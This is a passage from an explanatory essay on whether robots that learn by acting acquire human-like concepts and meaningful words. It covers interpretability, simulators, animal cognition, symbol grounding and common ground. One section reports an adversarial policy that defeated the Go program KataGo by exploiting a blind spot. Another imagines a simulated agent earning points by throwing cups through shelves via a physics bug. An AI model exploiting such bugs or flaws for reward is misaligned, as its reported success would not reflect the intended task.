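Hilton and colleagues propose that a network usually develops features people can interpret if, and only if, its training is varied enough. The variety has to be at the same level as the features, whether that is small visual patterns, whole objects or the rules of the game. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects, and the researchers found recognisable features for them. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and features for those were much harder to interpret. The features must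 also matter to the task. Varied training alone would not teach the cup robot about spills if spilling were never penalised.

The researchers call their hypothesis "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

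To distinguish two things that usually occur together, an agent also needs to encounter one without the other. In other experiments with CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers then moved it, agents often ran past it to the end. During training, they had never needed to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

### Errors in the simulator

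An agent whose only experience is in a simulator cannot tell an error in the program from a law of nature. For example, many simulators calculate positions only at intervals. If the interval is a hundredth of a second, a cup thrown at 5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres between calculations. It may pass through a shelf 2 centimetres thick because the program never registers a collision. If this earned points, the agent could learn to throw cups through shelves, and its concept of solidity would apply only to slow-moving objects.

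Agents can also learn accidental details of their training world. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels seem to have memorised how many steps were left in each level, and their features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

Varying friction, mass and lighting during training helps, but it doesn't correct an error that every version of the simulator shares. If all the simulated cups are rigid, the agent will never learn that a paper cup crumples when squeezed.

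*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025), notes that agents trained in simulators mastered many games but did not carry that success over to real-world problems. One reason it gives, beyond inaccurate physics, is that simulated problems have precise rewards and clear limits, whereas real problems are open-ended. Practice with real cups would expose an agent's errors about shelves, but someone would still have to decide what counts as handling a cup well.

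### Inborn expectations

Animals seem less ready than an untrained network to learn whatever rules hold in the world they grow up in. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in chambers where screens displayed a virtual world. Newly hatched chicks become attached to a moving object and try to stay near it, so researchers can test where the chicks expect the object to be.

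In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single virtual object that never went behind anything. The researchers then showed the object moving behind one of two screens. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it out of sight to one side. Seven of the eight chicks still went to the correct screen more often than chance.

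In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a natural world and four in an unnatural one, where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. The four chicks raised there saw this thousands of times. Yet when the researchers tested them, all four spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared, just like the chicks from the natural world.

The second result may have a simpler explanation than object permanence, which is that the chicks just went to where they last saw the object. The moving screen in the first experiment makes that explanation less likely, but those chicks had not grown up with teleporting objects. Either way, the chicks in the unnatural world failed to learn a perfectly regular rule. A network that started with random weights and was trained to predict the same videos would probably learn it, because the unnatural world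 was just as predictable as the natural one.

Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation develops before hatching. Before an animal can see, waves of activity cross its retina as connected patches that move along continuous paths, much as objects do. A period of early learning could then make the expectation lasting. Experience still matters, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about do worse on tests of object permanence.

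Brains may also have some spatial structure before they have much experience of space. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that grid-cell activity can appear before an animal begins to navigate. They think movement then aligns this structure with the animal's surroundings.

If human infants are like chicks in this respect, people don't learn object permanence by handling things. A robot could still learn it that way, because real objects persist, but its expectation might be easier to overturn than a person's. If a faulty camera made cups seem to swap places for a week, a robot that kept learning might conclude that cups do this, while a person would suspect the camera. Engineers could try to make the robot more like an animal. Wood and colleagues propose a "prenatal" phase, in which a network trains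 on internally generated patterns before it sees the world.

### Needs and feelings

Living in the physical world doesn't guarantee a detailed model of it. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and Pezzulo and colleagues report that most of the variation in their activity reflects a largely preset system for sequencing the worm's movements. A more complex animal needs a richer model, but its needs still influence what the model contains.

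Pezzulo and colleagues describe five kinds of brain system that support the world models of people and other animals. These systems help them navigate, perceive affordances, explore, regulate their bodies, and tell the effects of their own actions from other events.

The brain regulates the body by inferring states such as hunger, cold and fatigue from internal signals and trying to meet needs before they become urgent. Its responses range from sweating to buying an umbrella. This system also gives people a sense of what is good or bad for them. A person values a cup of hot tea on a cold day because of how it will make them feel, whereas a robot carrying the tea might only earn a point for delivering it.

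To identify events that a person has caused, the brain relies on a copy of each motor command, or a prediction of what the movement will feel like. It uses this to dampen the sensations it expects, so someone who bumps a table is less surprised when the cups rattle than if they had rattled on their own. A robot that couldn't distinguish events it caused from other events might treat a cup it had nudged as something that moves by itself.

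Pezzulo and colleagues write that several features of these systems are "largely missing" from current embodied AI: spontaneous brain activity as a basis for learning, the role of action in aligning that activity with the world, self-directed learning, and abilities, such as reasoning, that grow out of the control of movement. Robots don't necessarily lack all five systems, though. Blind navigation agents form maps, and the agent in the Obstacle Tower explored because surprising results earned it reward. Dreamer agents predict the results of their own actions, so they could use a mismatch between prediction and observation to infer that something else caused an event.

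Among the influences on human concepts, bodily regulation has the weakest counterpart in robots. A robot can monitor its battery, but a low reading doesn't change its behaviour unless an engineer has built in a response or made the reward depend on it. This difference probably matters little for concepts such as "behind" or "heavy", and much more for "refreshing" or "painful". It could matter little or much for "fragile", because a robot can learn which cups break without being upset when one does.

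The review doesn't compare agents with and without needs to test these predictions. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They think active and passive learners might form similar representations of some things, such as space.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go

Even a very skilled agent can lack a concept that its skill seems to require. In the board game Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. A group that can't be captured is alive, and judging which groups are alive is a basic skill in the game.

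*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an artificial opponent trained to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent led KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a closed loop, then captured the group. In one game, an expert player on the research team found a move that would have saved the group, and the researchers judged that a human could easily have saved it. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs have trouble judging looped groups because these are normally very rare.

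KataGo had no body, but it learned by acting, in games against itself. A robot could develop the same kind of blind spot if its practice seldom included some arrangement of objects. It might handle separate cups perfectly but fail with two stuck together. The theorem on world models doesn't rule this out, because it assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth, which is a much stronger condition than beating ordinary opponents.

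The comparison is limited because the artificial opponent had trained specifically to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, while a robot in a kitchen faces no such opponent. People have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. But people don't share KataGo's blind spot, so its ordinary games gave them little reason to suspect it.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. It learned from 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further to output the force on each planet.

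Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's estimates of the force did not fit this law. When the researchers used a program to find formulas that matched the estimates, it produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The strange formulas are best read as descriptions of poor estimates, since there is no evidence that the network calculated cosines.

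*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, which began as random numbers. The codes for neighbouring positions therefore started out no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud.

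Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. In the experiment's units, with Δt = 0.2, the bend is 0.04 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network given only two positions has to calculate this bend, which depends on the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done.

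The probe results followed this pattern:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, because many positions help average out noise. But even the lower scores were about 0.9, so both kinds of information were fairly easy to read from both networks. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which can't establish that a network used a quantity detected in it.

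These results are evidence that a thing can have more than one good summary. The same orbits had two, and a choice about memory determined which was easier to find in the network. But people had already discovered both, which is some evidence that there are only a few.

This case applies to robots less directly than Go does, because these networks learned only from observation. A robot that pushes things would benefit more from representing forces. If something knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its old positions would give the wrong prediction, while a rule based on force would work again once it was given two new positions. A robot that handles cups causes such disturbances all the time. It could still use a separate rule for each kind of push, though, which would be closer to what Vafa and colleagues found.

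Newton's law is also the wrong standard for judging whether an agent's concepts resemble people's. Most people can catch a cup without knowing the law, and astronomers predicted orbits long before anyone knew it. The network's failure shows that accurate prediction doesn't require the correct physical law. To find out whether a robot's concept of weight is like ours, researchers could teach the robot a new task that depends on weight, using only a few examples, and see whether it generalises as people do.

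### Will learning from experience lead to non-human reasoning?

Silver and Sutton also expect AI systems to learn mainly by interacting with their environments, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion to that of the two-step argument. They predict that such systems will develop powerful non-human ways of reasoning. They argue that human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that a system that learns from experience could discover better ones. A system that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. One that learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

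Silver and Sutton's main example of unfamiliar reasoning is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They say that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But its proofs must follow the same formal rules as human proofs, and they concern the same statements. Similarly, a robot could clear a table using a plan that no person would think of, while still keeping track of the same cups a person would. So unfamiliar reasoning doesn't require unfamiliar concepts of objects, although Silver and Sutton warn that it may make systems harder to interpret.

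AlphaProof is weak evidence for Silver and Sutton's prediction about physical agents, because mathematics involves no physical objects or forces. Physics World reports that Silver has compared learning from experience to a baby exploring its world. Babies come to think as people do, but they have human bodies and needs, as well as whatever expectations they are born with, and they grow up among other people. Silver and Sutton's agents would lack most of this. However, Silver and Sutton suggest that users could set the agents' goals and give feedback that adjusts their rewards, which would give the agents some contact with human concerns.

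## Does acting in the world give words their meaning?

Even if a robot's concept of a cup were close to ours, the second step of the argument would also require the robot's word "cup" to be about cups. If ants crawling over sand happened to trace "cup", a passer-by could read it, but all of its meaning would come from the passer-by. Philosophers call meaning "intrinsic" if it does not depend on an interpreter. They disagree about whether a machine's words can have intrinsic meaning, and whether the machine would have to act in the world to get it.

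### Harnad's dictionary

The usual statement of the problem comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, never to an actual object such as a cup. A computer that handles symbols only by their shapes seems to be in the same position.

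A dictionary has a limited number of words, so following its definitions must eventually lead back to a word already looked up. An invented dictionary of five words shows how, with all other words left out of the definitions.

| Word | Definition | Words the learner must already know |
|---|---|---|
| cup | a thing to hold liquid | hold, liquid |
| liquid | what one can pour | pour |
| pour | to tip liquid from a cup | liquid, cup |
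| hold | to keep in the hand | hand |
| hand | the part one holds with | hold |

Someone who knows none of the words "liquid", "hand", "hold", "cup" and "pour" can't learn any of them from definitions that use only those words. Someone who already knows "liquid" and "hand" can learn "hold", then "cup", then "pour". Knowing one word is never enough, because "liquid" and "pour" are defined using each other, as are "hold" and "hand". In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a December 2025 response to recent work, Harnad says the smallest sufficient set for a full dictionary can be as small as 1,000 words, which are among those that children learn earliest.

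Harnad's remedy in 1990 was to have the learner learn its first words through the senses. It would need "iconic" representations, which preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, and "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish, for example, cups from other things. The name "cup" would attach to the categorical representation of cups, and the learner could then combine names grounded in this way to define new ones. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the distinguishing features.

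Roboticists tried to put such ideas into practice. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) mentions Roy's simulation of robots that acquired language through sight and hearing, and Steels's claim that the symbol grounding problem had been solved to some extent. Language models then revived the problem, because they learned to use words fluently from text alone.

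### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the problem for language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages are about, but it learns to predict very well how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying itself.

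Bender and Koller's octopus story is meant to show that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. For them, meaning is a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus has only the expressions. They also predicted that the octopus would be found out if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it could not give a useful answer.

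That prediction has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; final version 2026) point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind. They therefore retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the change. This leaves only the intuition that the octopus's messages would not be about coconuts, however well it replied. No conversation with the octopus could test that intuition, since its replies could be perfect.

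Other researchers think the patterns in text carry more meaning than the story suggests. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, which a model can learn from text. Søgaard argues that models can probably learn reference itself from text, because the statistics of words are stable across languages and kinds of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a compelling answer to Harnad's problem if it is right.

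A match of structure does not establish which word goes with which thing. In the earlier example, swapping the labels "mug" and "jar" made a robot's ranking identical to people's. A large structure might fit the world in only one way, and someone with access to both could then match the words to things, but the octopus has only the structure.

### Five things called grounding

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate them as follows (the cup examples are not theirs).

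| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Cup" and actual cups |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Cup" and a remembered image of one, or the movement of gripping it |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Cup" and "saucer", "mug" and "drink" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | Two people settling which cup "the cup" means |
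| Epistemic | An expression and stored facts | "Cup" and a database entry on how much one holds |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. For example, if "cup" gets its meaning from a remembered image, something still has to make the image about cups. If the image is about cups because it resembles them, then the resemblance grounds the word. Two speakers can agree on how to use a word only if their own representations are already about something. The main exception is words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow.

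This is a fair objection to the idea that linking words to images is enough. It is less damaging to Harnad's view, because his learner has to sort actual cups from actual bowls, and can only do so if something about the cups affects its senses. Such a learner would probably have referential grounding too.

### Two conditions for being about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière say a basic internal state must meet two conditions to be about something in the world, both of which they take from mainstream philosophical theories of representation.

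The first is that the state carries information about the thing through some chain of causes, and that the system uses the state because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only to something that uses it to find or avoid fire. Researchers can use probes to test whether a network's state carries the information, and interventions to test whether the network uses it.

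The second condition is that evolution or learning selected the state because it carried this information, which makes carrying it the state's function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts have persisted. In the same way, cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so it is an error when an optical illusion sets them off with no edge there.

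Without a training history, it would be hard to say what counts as a mistake. Suppose a pattern in the cup robot's network occurs when the camera shows either a cup or a roll of tape. We could call it a cup detector that sometimes goes wrong, or a perfect detector of cups and rolls of tape. If training preserved the pattern because it helped the robot earn points for cups, and tape earned nothing, the first description is better.

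The second condition has an odd consequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to be identical to those of a trained one. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its internal states would be about nothing, because it has no history. On this account, even the most thorough examination of a network could not establish that its words have meaning unless we also knew how the network came to be as it is.

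The conditions are also fairly easy to meet. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the two philosophers write that what matters is whether training selected the internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied that engineers choose the internal states of an ordinary feedback controller for the same purpose. In the paper, the philosophers accept that quite simple systems can have states with intrinsic meaning, and that such states don't amount to understanding, since cells that detect edges don't understand edges. So even if a robot's word "cup" refers to cups, the robot may understand very little about them.

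### A model that has only read

A text-only model has had no direct contact with cups, but the people who wrote its training text have. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people talk about enriched uranium. They have never encountered any, but their words still refer to it because a chain of testimony links them to people who have.

Selection is the harder condition for a text model to meet, because its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next piece of text. The main argument that a text model can meet it is that later training adds a standard that depends on the world. Suppose a model gives two answers about whether a metal cup is safe in a microwave, and a person marks the correct one as better. Training then makes that answer more probable and the other less probable. Over many such comparisons, training preserves internal states that carry information about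 metal and microwaves because those states lead to true answers.

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models are already impressive without the procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning is a separate question from how impressive its output is. A simple animal can have meaningful internal states without doing anything impressive.

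The argument depends on people rewarding true answers, but in practice they reward answers they believe. If everyone who compared the answers thought metal cups were safe in microwaves, training would favour the false answer, and we could naturally conclude that the internal states had the function of tracking opinion. In its example, the paper avoids this problem by assuming that the judges rank answers only by how much truth they contain.

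More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough to give words meaning in limited domains. People can describe one state of affairs in a huge number of ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the state than by memorising descriptions. Their example is the Othello network, whose predictions changed to fit when researchers edited its internal record of the board. But a game is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a recipe doesn't determine where the cups are in anyone's kitchen. Vafa and colleagues also found that such networks sometimes recovered only enough of the board to identify the legal moves, so their internal states may represent legal moves more than tiles.

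### A robot that has only practised

The cup robot trained by reinforcement learning alone meets both conditions more directly. Cups affect its camera, and it earns points only if cups end up on the shelf, whatever anyone believes about them. The Sokoban agent also meets both conditions. It used its internal plans, and training preserved those plans because they helped it solve puzzles.

If the robot practised only in a simulator, though, its training selected states that tracked simulated cups. Once engineers copy the network to a real arm, those states carry information about real cups, but real cups have not yet influenced which states were selected. Further practice on the real arm would change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière think even a brief period of learning would begin to give their accidental model the functions it lacks, and the same should hold for the robot.

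This robot has no words. Harnad writes that once someone has learned a category directly, learning the community's word for it is trivial. That is true if the category is the one the community has in mind. A robot that earns points for moving cups might have a category closer to "thing my gripper can lift onto the shelf", which would exclude a cup that was too wide and include a tin of beans. If an engineer attached the word "cup" to that category, the word would refer to things in the world, but it would not mean what people mean by it.

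Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest in their blog post that, because AI systems have such unusual training and standards of success, what their internal states are about may be partly or wholly "alien" to us. Acting in the world can therefore connect a robot's internal states to things without giving its words human meanings. The two-step argument requires both the connection and the human meanings.

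### A robot built on a language model

A language model can also be given a robot body without any effect on what its words mean. In SayCan, a 2022 Google system, a language model splits an instruction into simple actions and a separate controller carries them out. The success or failure of those actions never changes the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to.

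They reach a similar conclusion about some models that receive images. They consider CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training had no clear standard of success beyond correct matching. So they hold that referential grounding depends on what a system's training selects for, and that a body and extra senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

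Vision-language-action models are different, because robot training changes the network that processes the words. If states linked to the word "cup" persist because they help the arm reach cups, the word has a second connection to cups besides the one from text. The blog post gives Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as examples of models whose training connects perception, action and success.

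This describes some of those models better than others. Training by imitation alone does not reward a policy for moving a cup to the shelf. The policy's states track cups because the demonstrator's movements tracked them, much as a text model's states depend on what writers knew. π\*0.6 also learned from the outcomes of its own attempts, so its connection to shirts and boxes is more direct, even though people judged those outcomes.

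These robots also start with human words, so they avoid attaching a word to the wrong category, but this advantage comes from text rather than from acting.

### Harnad's case for acting

Harnad's recent position is the closest to the two-step argument. He now insists that grounding requires movement as well as the senses. A learner grounds its first words through what he calls direct grounding, using trial and error with correction to find out which features of things let it do the right thing with them. Only then can it ground further words indirectly, through definitions made of words it has already grounded.

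Harnad measures machines against two versions of Turing's test. A system passes T2 if people can't distinguish its use of words from a person's, and T3 if they also can't distinguish how it interacts with the things those words refer to. He says that language models pass T2 by cheating, since they find patterns in an enormous amount of text written by people whose words were already grounded. He also thinks they can't use indirect grounding, because they have no grounded words to start from.

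Harnad's account fits what people born blind know about colour, since touch and movement have already grounded many of their other words. It also implies that a person can learn what a word means from a language model that, in his view, means nothing by it. A definition helps a learner if its words are grounded for the learner, even if they are not grounded for the source.

However, the account assumes that a chain of definitions must begin with the learner's own actions, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny. The circular dictionary shows that definitions alone are not enough, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because a text model's training also includes people's judgements about which answers are true.

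It is also unclear how much a robot must be able to do for its words to have meaning. If it needs the full range of human abilities, no present robot has any grounded words, and a machine that handled cups perfectly but could not tie a shoelace would mean nothing by "cup". Harnad's set of 1,000 words suggests a lower standard, in which a robot might need to learn only that many categories, roughly, by trial and error and could learn the rest from definitions. Today's robots don't clearly meet this standard either, because most of them learned words from text first and movements by imitation.

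### Whether robots only process representations

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. They set this out formally. Let h be a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The model is reliable in that situation if

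P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim in the output is also in the human set. When an Air Canada chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, its output contained a claim outside the human set, and this is how Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination.

The formula compares a model with people, not with the world. If reliable texts all contained the same error, a model that repeated it would pass. So the formula can't show whether a model's words are grounded. Floridi and colleagues base their conclusion that they aren't on another part of the framework, a diagram in which an arrow for experience leads from people to the world. The model has no such arrow, a premise they argue for but don't derive from the mathematics. Harnad agrees with them about language models, but calls the arrow a pale abstraction because it leaves out the ability to do things.

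Floridi and colleagues also deny that present-day robots have grounding, which conflicts with the two-step argument. They say that a robot processes digital representations of sensor data and has no experience of the world, and they treat a camera image as more content, like text. Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one that retrained GPT-4o-mini) found that a matching scene helped models predict a word by more than word co-occurrence could explain, and that disabling some of the components that carried this information made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues again object that these models had only linked one set of representations to another.

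The same reasoning seems to apply to people. The brain receives electrical signals from the eye, not light. If processing signals rules out contact with the world, people have no contact either. The difference would have to lie in conscious experience, and Floridi and colleagues contrast "experiential" systems with "representational" ones. But then they are assuming that words refer only if the speaker has experiences, a much stronger claim than Harnad's. They accept that philosophers still disagree about whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could have grounding.

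They add that speakers must be able to give reasons for their claims and take responsibility for them. This may be necessary for proper assertion, but it is a demanding requirement for reference. An eighteen-month-old can't justify anything, yet when she points and says "cup", she seems to be talking about the cup.

### Whether only organisms have grounding

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (the journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper came out in 2026), thinks the debate about grounding mistakenly starts with words. A cat tracks a mouse's position and speed without any words, and a child learns to deal with cats before she learns what to call them. Cojocariu concludes that an organism achieves grounding through encounters that matter to it. Words are then coordinated with the result, so it makes no sense to look for grounding in the words themselves.

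His best argument is that the world selected frogs' internal states, because frogs whose eyes failed to detect flies went hungry, whereas a language model's states persist if they produce text that people approve of. Those people know about the world, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text, so its connection to the world depends on theirs. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that later training grounds a text model, and it fits the problem of judges who share a false belief.

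But the argument is much weaker against robots. If a program awards a point whenever a cup is on the shelf, the robot's success depends on the cup and not on anyone's opinion of a text. Cojocariu also requires that encounters matter to the learner, as finding flies matters to a frog, and this would still exclude the robot. Cojocariu assumes that this requirement is essential to reference, but it may explain only why animals came to have states that refer.

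Cojocariu's own example of imagined settlers on Mars also separates robots from text models. The settlers bring a language model from Earth. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, so they begin to use "heavy" and "light" differently, and "outside" comes to mean a place where people die without protection. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. But a robot that kept learning as it lifted cups would adjust to the lower gravity by itself, as the settlers do.

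The example is also weaker evidence against the language model than it seems. The advice about fresh air is wrong on Mars, and it can be wrong only if it is about something. Someone who had read about Mars in an outdated book would also make mistakes, but they would still be about Mars.

### Do people use the motor system to understand words?

If people understand words such as "grasp" partly by using the brain systems that control grasping, that would be a reason to think a speaker needs a body. Floridi and colleagues rely on this idea, which they take from Gallese and Lakoff.

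The best-known behavioural evidence was an experiment that the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense, answering with a hand movement either towards or away from the body. They responded faster when their movement matched the one in the sentence. "Maria passed you the cup", for example, describes movement towards the reader, so people should answer faster when they pull the hand in. This result, known as the action-sentence compatibility effect, suggested that readers prepare the movement they read about.

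In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, reported that they had tried to repeat one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, following a plan registered in advance. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. This result deserves more weight than the original because the study was far larger and the researchers could not adjust their analysis after seeing the data.

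The failure doesn't affect other kinds of evidence. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Activity rose in or near the areas that control the tongue, fingers and feet. But a scan, like a probe, can detect activity related to a movement without showing that the reader needs that activity to understand the word. The activity might follow once the reader has understood.

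Dove takes a middle position, which Floridi and colleagues also discuss. He thinks the senses and movement ground only part of what people know about meanings, and that language supplies the rest. On this view, people need their bodies to get started, but can then reason about distant events and abstract ideas with little help from them. Blind people's knowledge of colour fits this view, as does the success of text-trained models at rating words for qualities that are neither sensory nor motor.

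All these experiments concern sensorimotor grounding, the link between a word and other representations in the same person's head. Even a strong compatibility effect would not have shown that a speaker needs a body for "cup" to refer to cups. The experiments also test adults who learned their words long ago. Someone might need to handle cups to acquire the concept but later understand the word without using the motor system. Pezzulo and colleagues' view that human language rests on earlier world models is a claim about how people acquire concepts, so it could be true even though the effect failed to replicate.

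## Would similar world models let people and machines understand each other?

A robot and a person could have matching concepts of a cup and still misunderstand each other, because neither would know that the concepts match. Two strangers may both know a city well, but "meet me at the fountain" works only if each has reason to think the other will choose the same fountain. For the second step of the argument to hold, each side therefore needs some way to find out what the other means, as well as a similar world model.

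### Common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that the blue cup leaks. If Ann doesn't know that Ben knows, she can't just say "not that one" and expect him to see why. *Contributing to Discourse* notes that what people take for granted in a conversation usually differs only slightly between them. Someone talking to a robot may take just as much for granted when the differences are much larger.

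People build common ground by seeking and giving evidence that they have understood each other. In one conversation that Clark and Brennan analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". On their account, he hasn't succeeded in asking his question until she shows that she has understood it. She might not have noticed that he spoke, heard him correctly, or understood the words.

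People in conversation try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough, which Clark and Brennan describe as "sufficient for current purposes". A nod, an "uh huh" or continued attention can be evidence of this. A fitting reply is better evidence, since someone who has misunderstood a question will often give an answer that doesn't make sense.

Speakers also leave a lot unsaid on purpose. Saying something rough and fixing it together often takes less total effort than composing a perfect sentence, though people prefer to correct their own mistakes, partly because a correction by the listener takes extra turns. In one experiment, a speaker described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a rising tone to invite his partner to say if the description wasn't enough. A robot that treats an instruction as complete will therefore misread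 many ordinary requests, because people expect the listener to help.

People looking at the same thing can still need to clear up misunderstandings about it. *Dissecting Common Ground* examines a case from an operating room in a teaching hospital, where people watching the same surgery had to sort out which structure a phrase referred to. They had human bodies, a shared language and the same view, but some of them were still learning to recognise the relevant structures.

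### Quine, Davidson and Wittgenstein

Three philosophers' ideas help show how much a shared physical world can contribute to mutual understanding. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", since anyone who points at one points at the other. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speaker ever did, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

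This matters less in a kitchen than it might seem, because the robot will bring the right thing if every translation of its word "cup" picks out the same object on the table. A more practical worry is that two translations could match for every cup so far but differ on the next one, perhaps because it is too wide for the robot's gripper.

Donald Davidson gave the shared world a larger role. He argued that thoughts and words get their content when two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. He also argued that an interpreter has to assume the speaker is right about most things, because otherwise she could not begin to match the speaker's words to the world. His account is probably the best philosophical support for the second step of the argument. But it requires the robot and the person to respond to cups together, which a robot that has only practised alone in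 a simulator has not done.

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Readers usually take him to mean that understanding requires a shared way of life as well as shared words. A lion has more in common with us than a robot does, because it lives with the same gravity and solid objects and also gets hungry and tired. If Wittgenstein is right, shared physics is far from enough for mutual understanding. But he gave no argument for the remark, and people understand some things about animals quite well, such as when a dog wants to go out. Similarly, it might be easy to talk with a robot about where the cups are, but much harder to discuss why someone keeps a cup she never uses.

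### "Put the fragile cup somewhere safe"

A robot might learn about fragility by breaking things, losing 10 points each time. It learns to use an object's material and thickness to estimate how likely a knock is to break it. Its engineers then attach the word "fragile" to that estimate. Later, its owner says, "Put the fragile cup somewhere safe."

If a thin crystal glass and a steel mug are on the table, the robot and its owner will agree that the glass is the fragile one. A person would be right to expect this without ever having discussed it with the robot.

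The invented numbers below show where they part. The owner's losses are in arbitrary units.

| Cup | Chance that a knock breaks it | Robot's expected loss | Owner's loss if it breaks | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal glass | 0.8 | 8 | 30 | 24 |
| Cheap thin tumbler | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Her grandmother's thick mug | 0.2 | 2 | 500 | 100 |
| Steel mug | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

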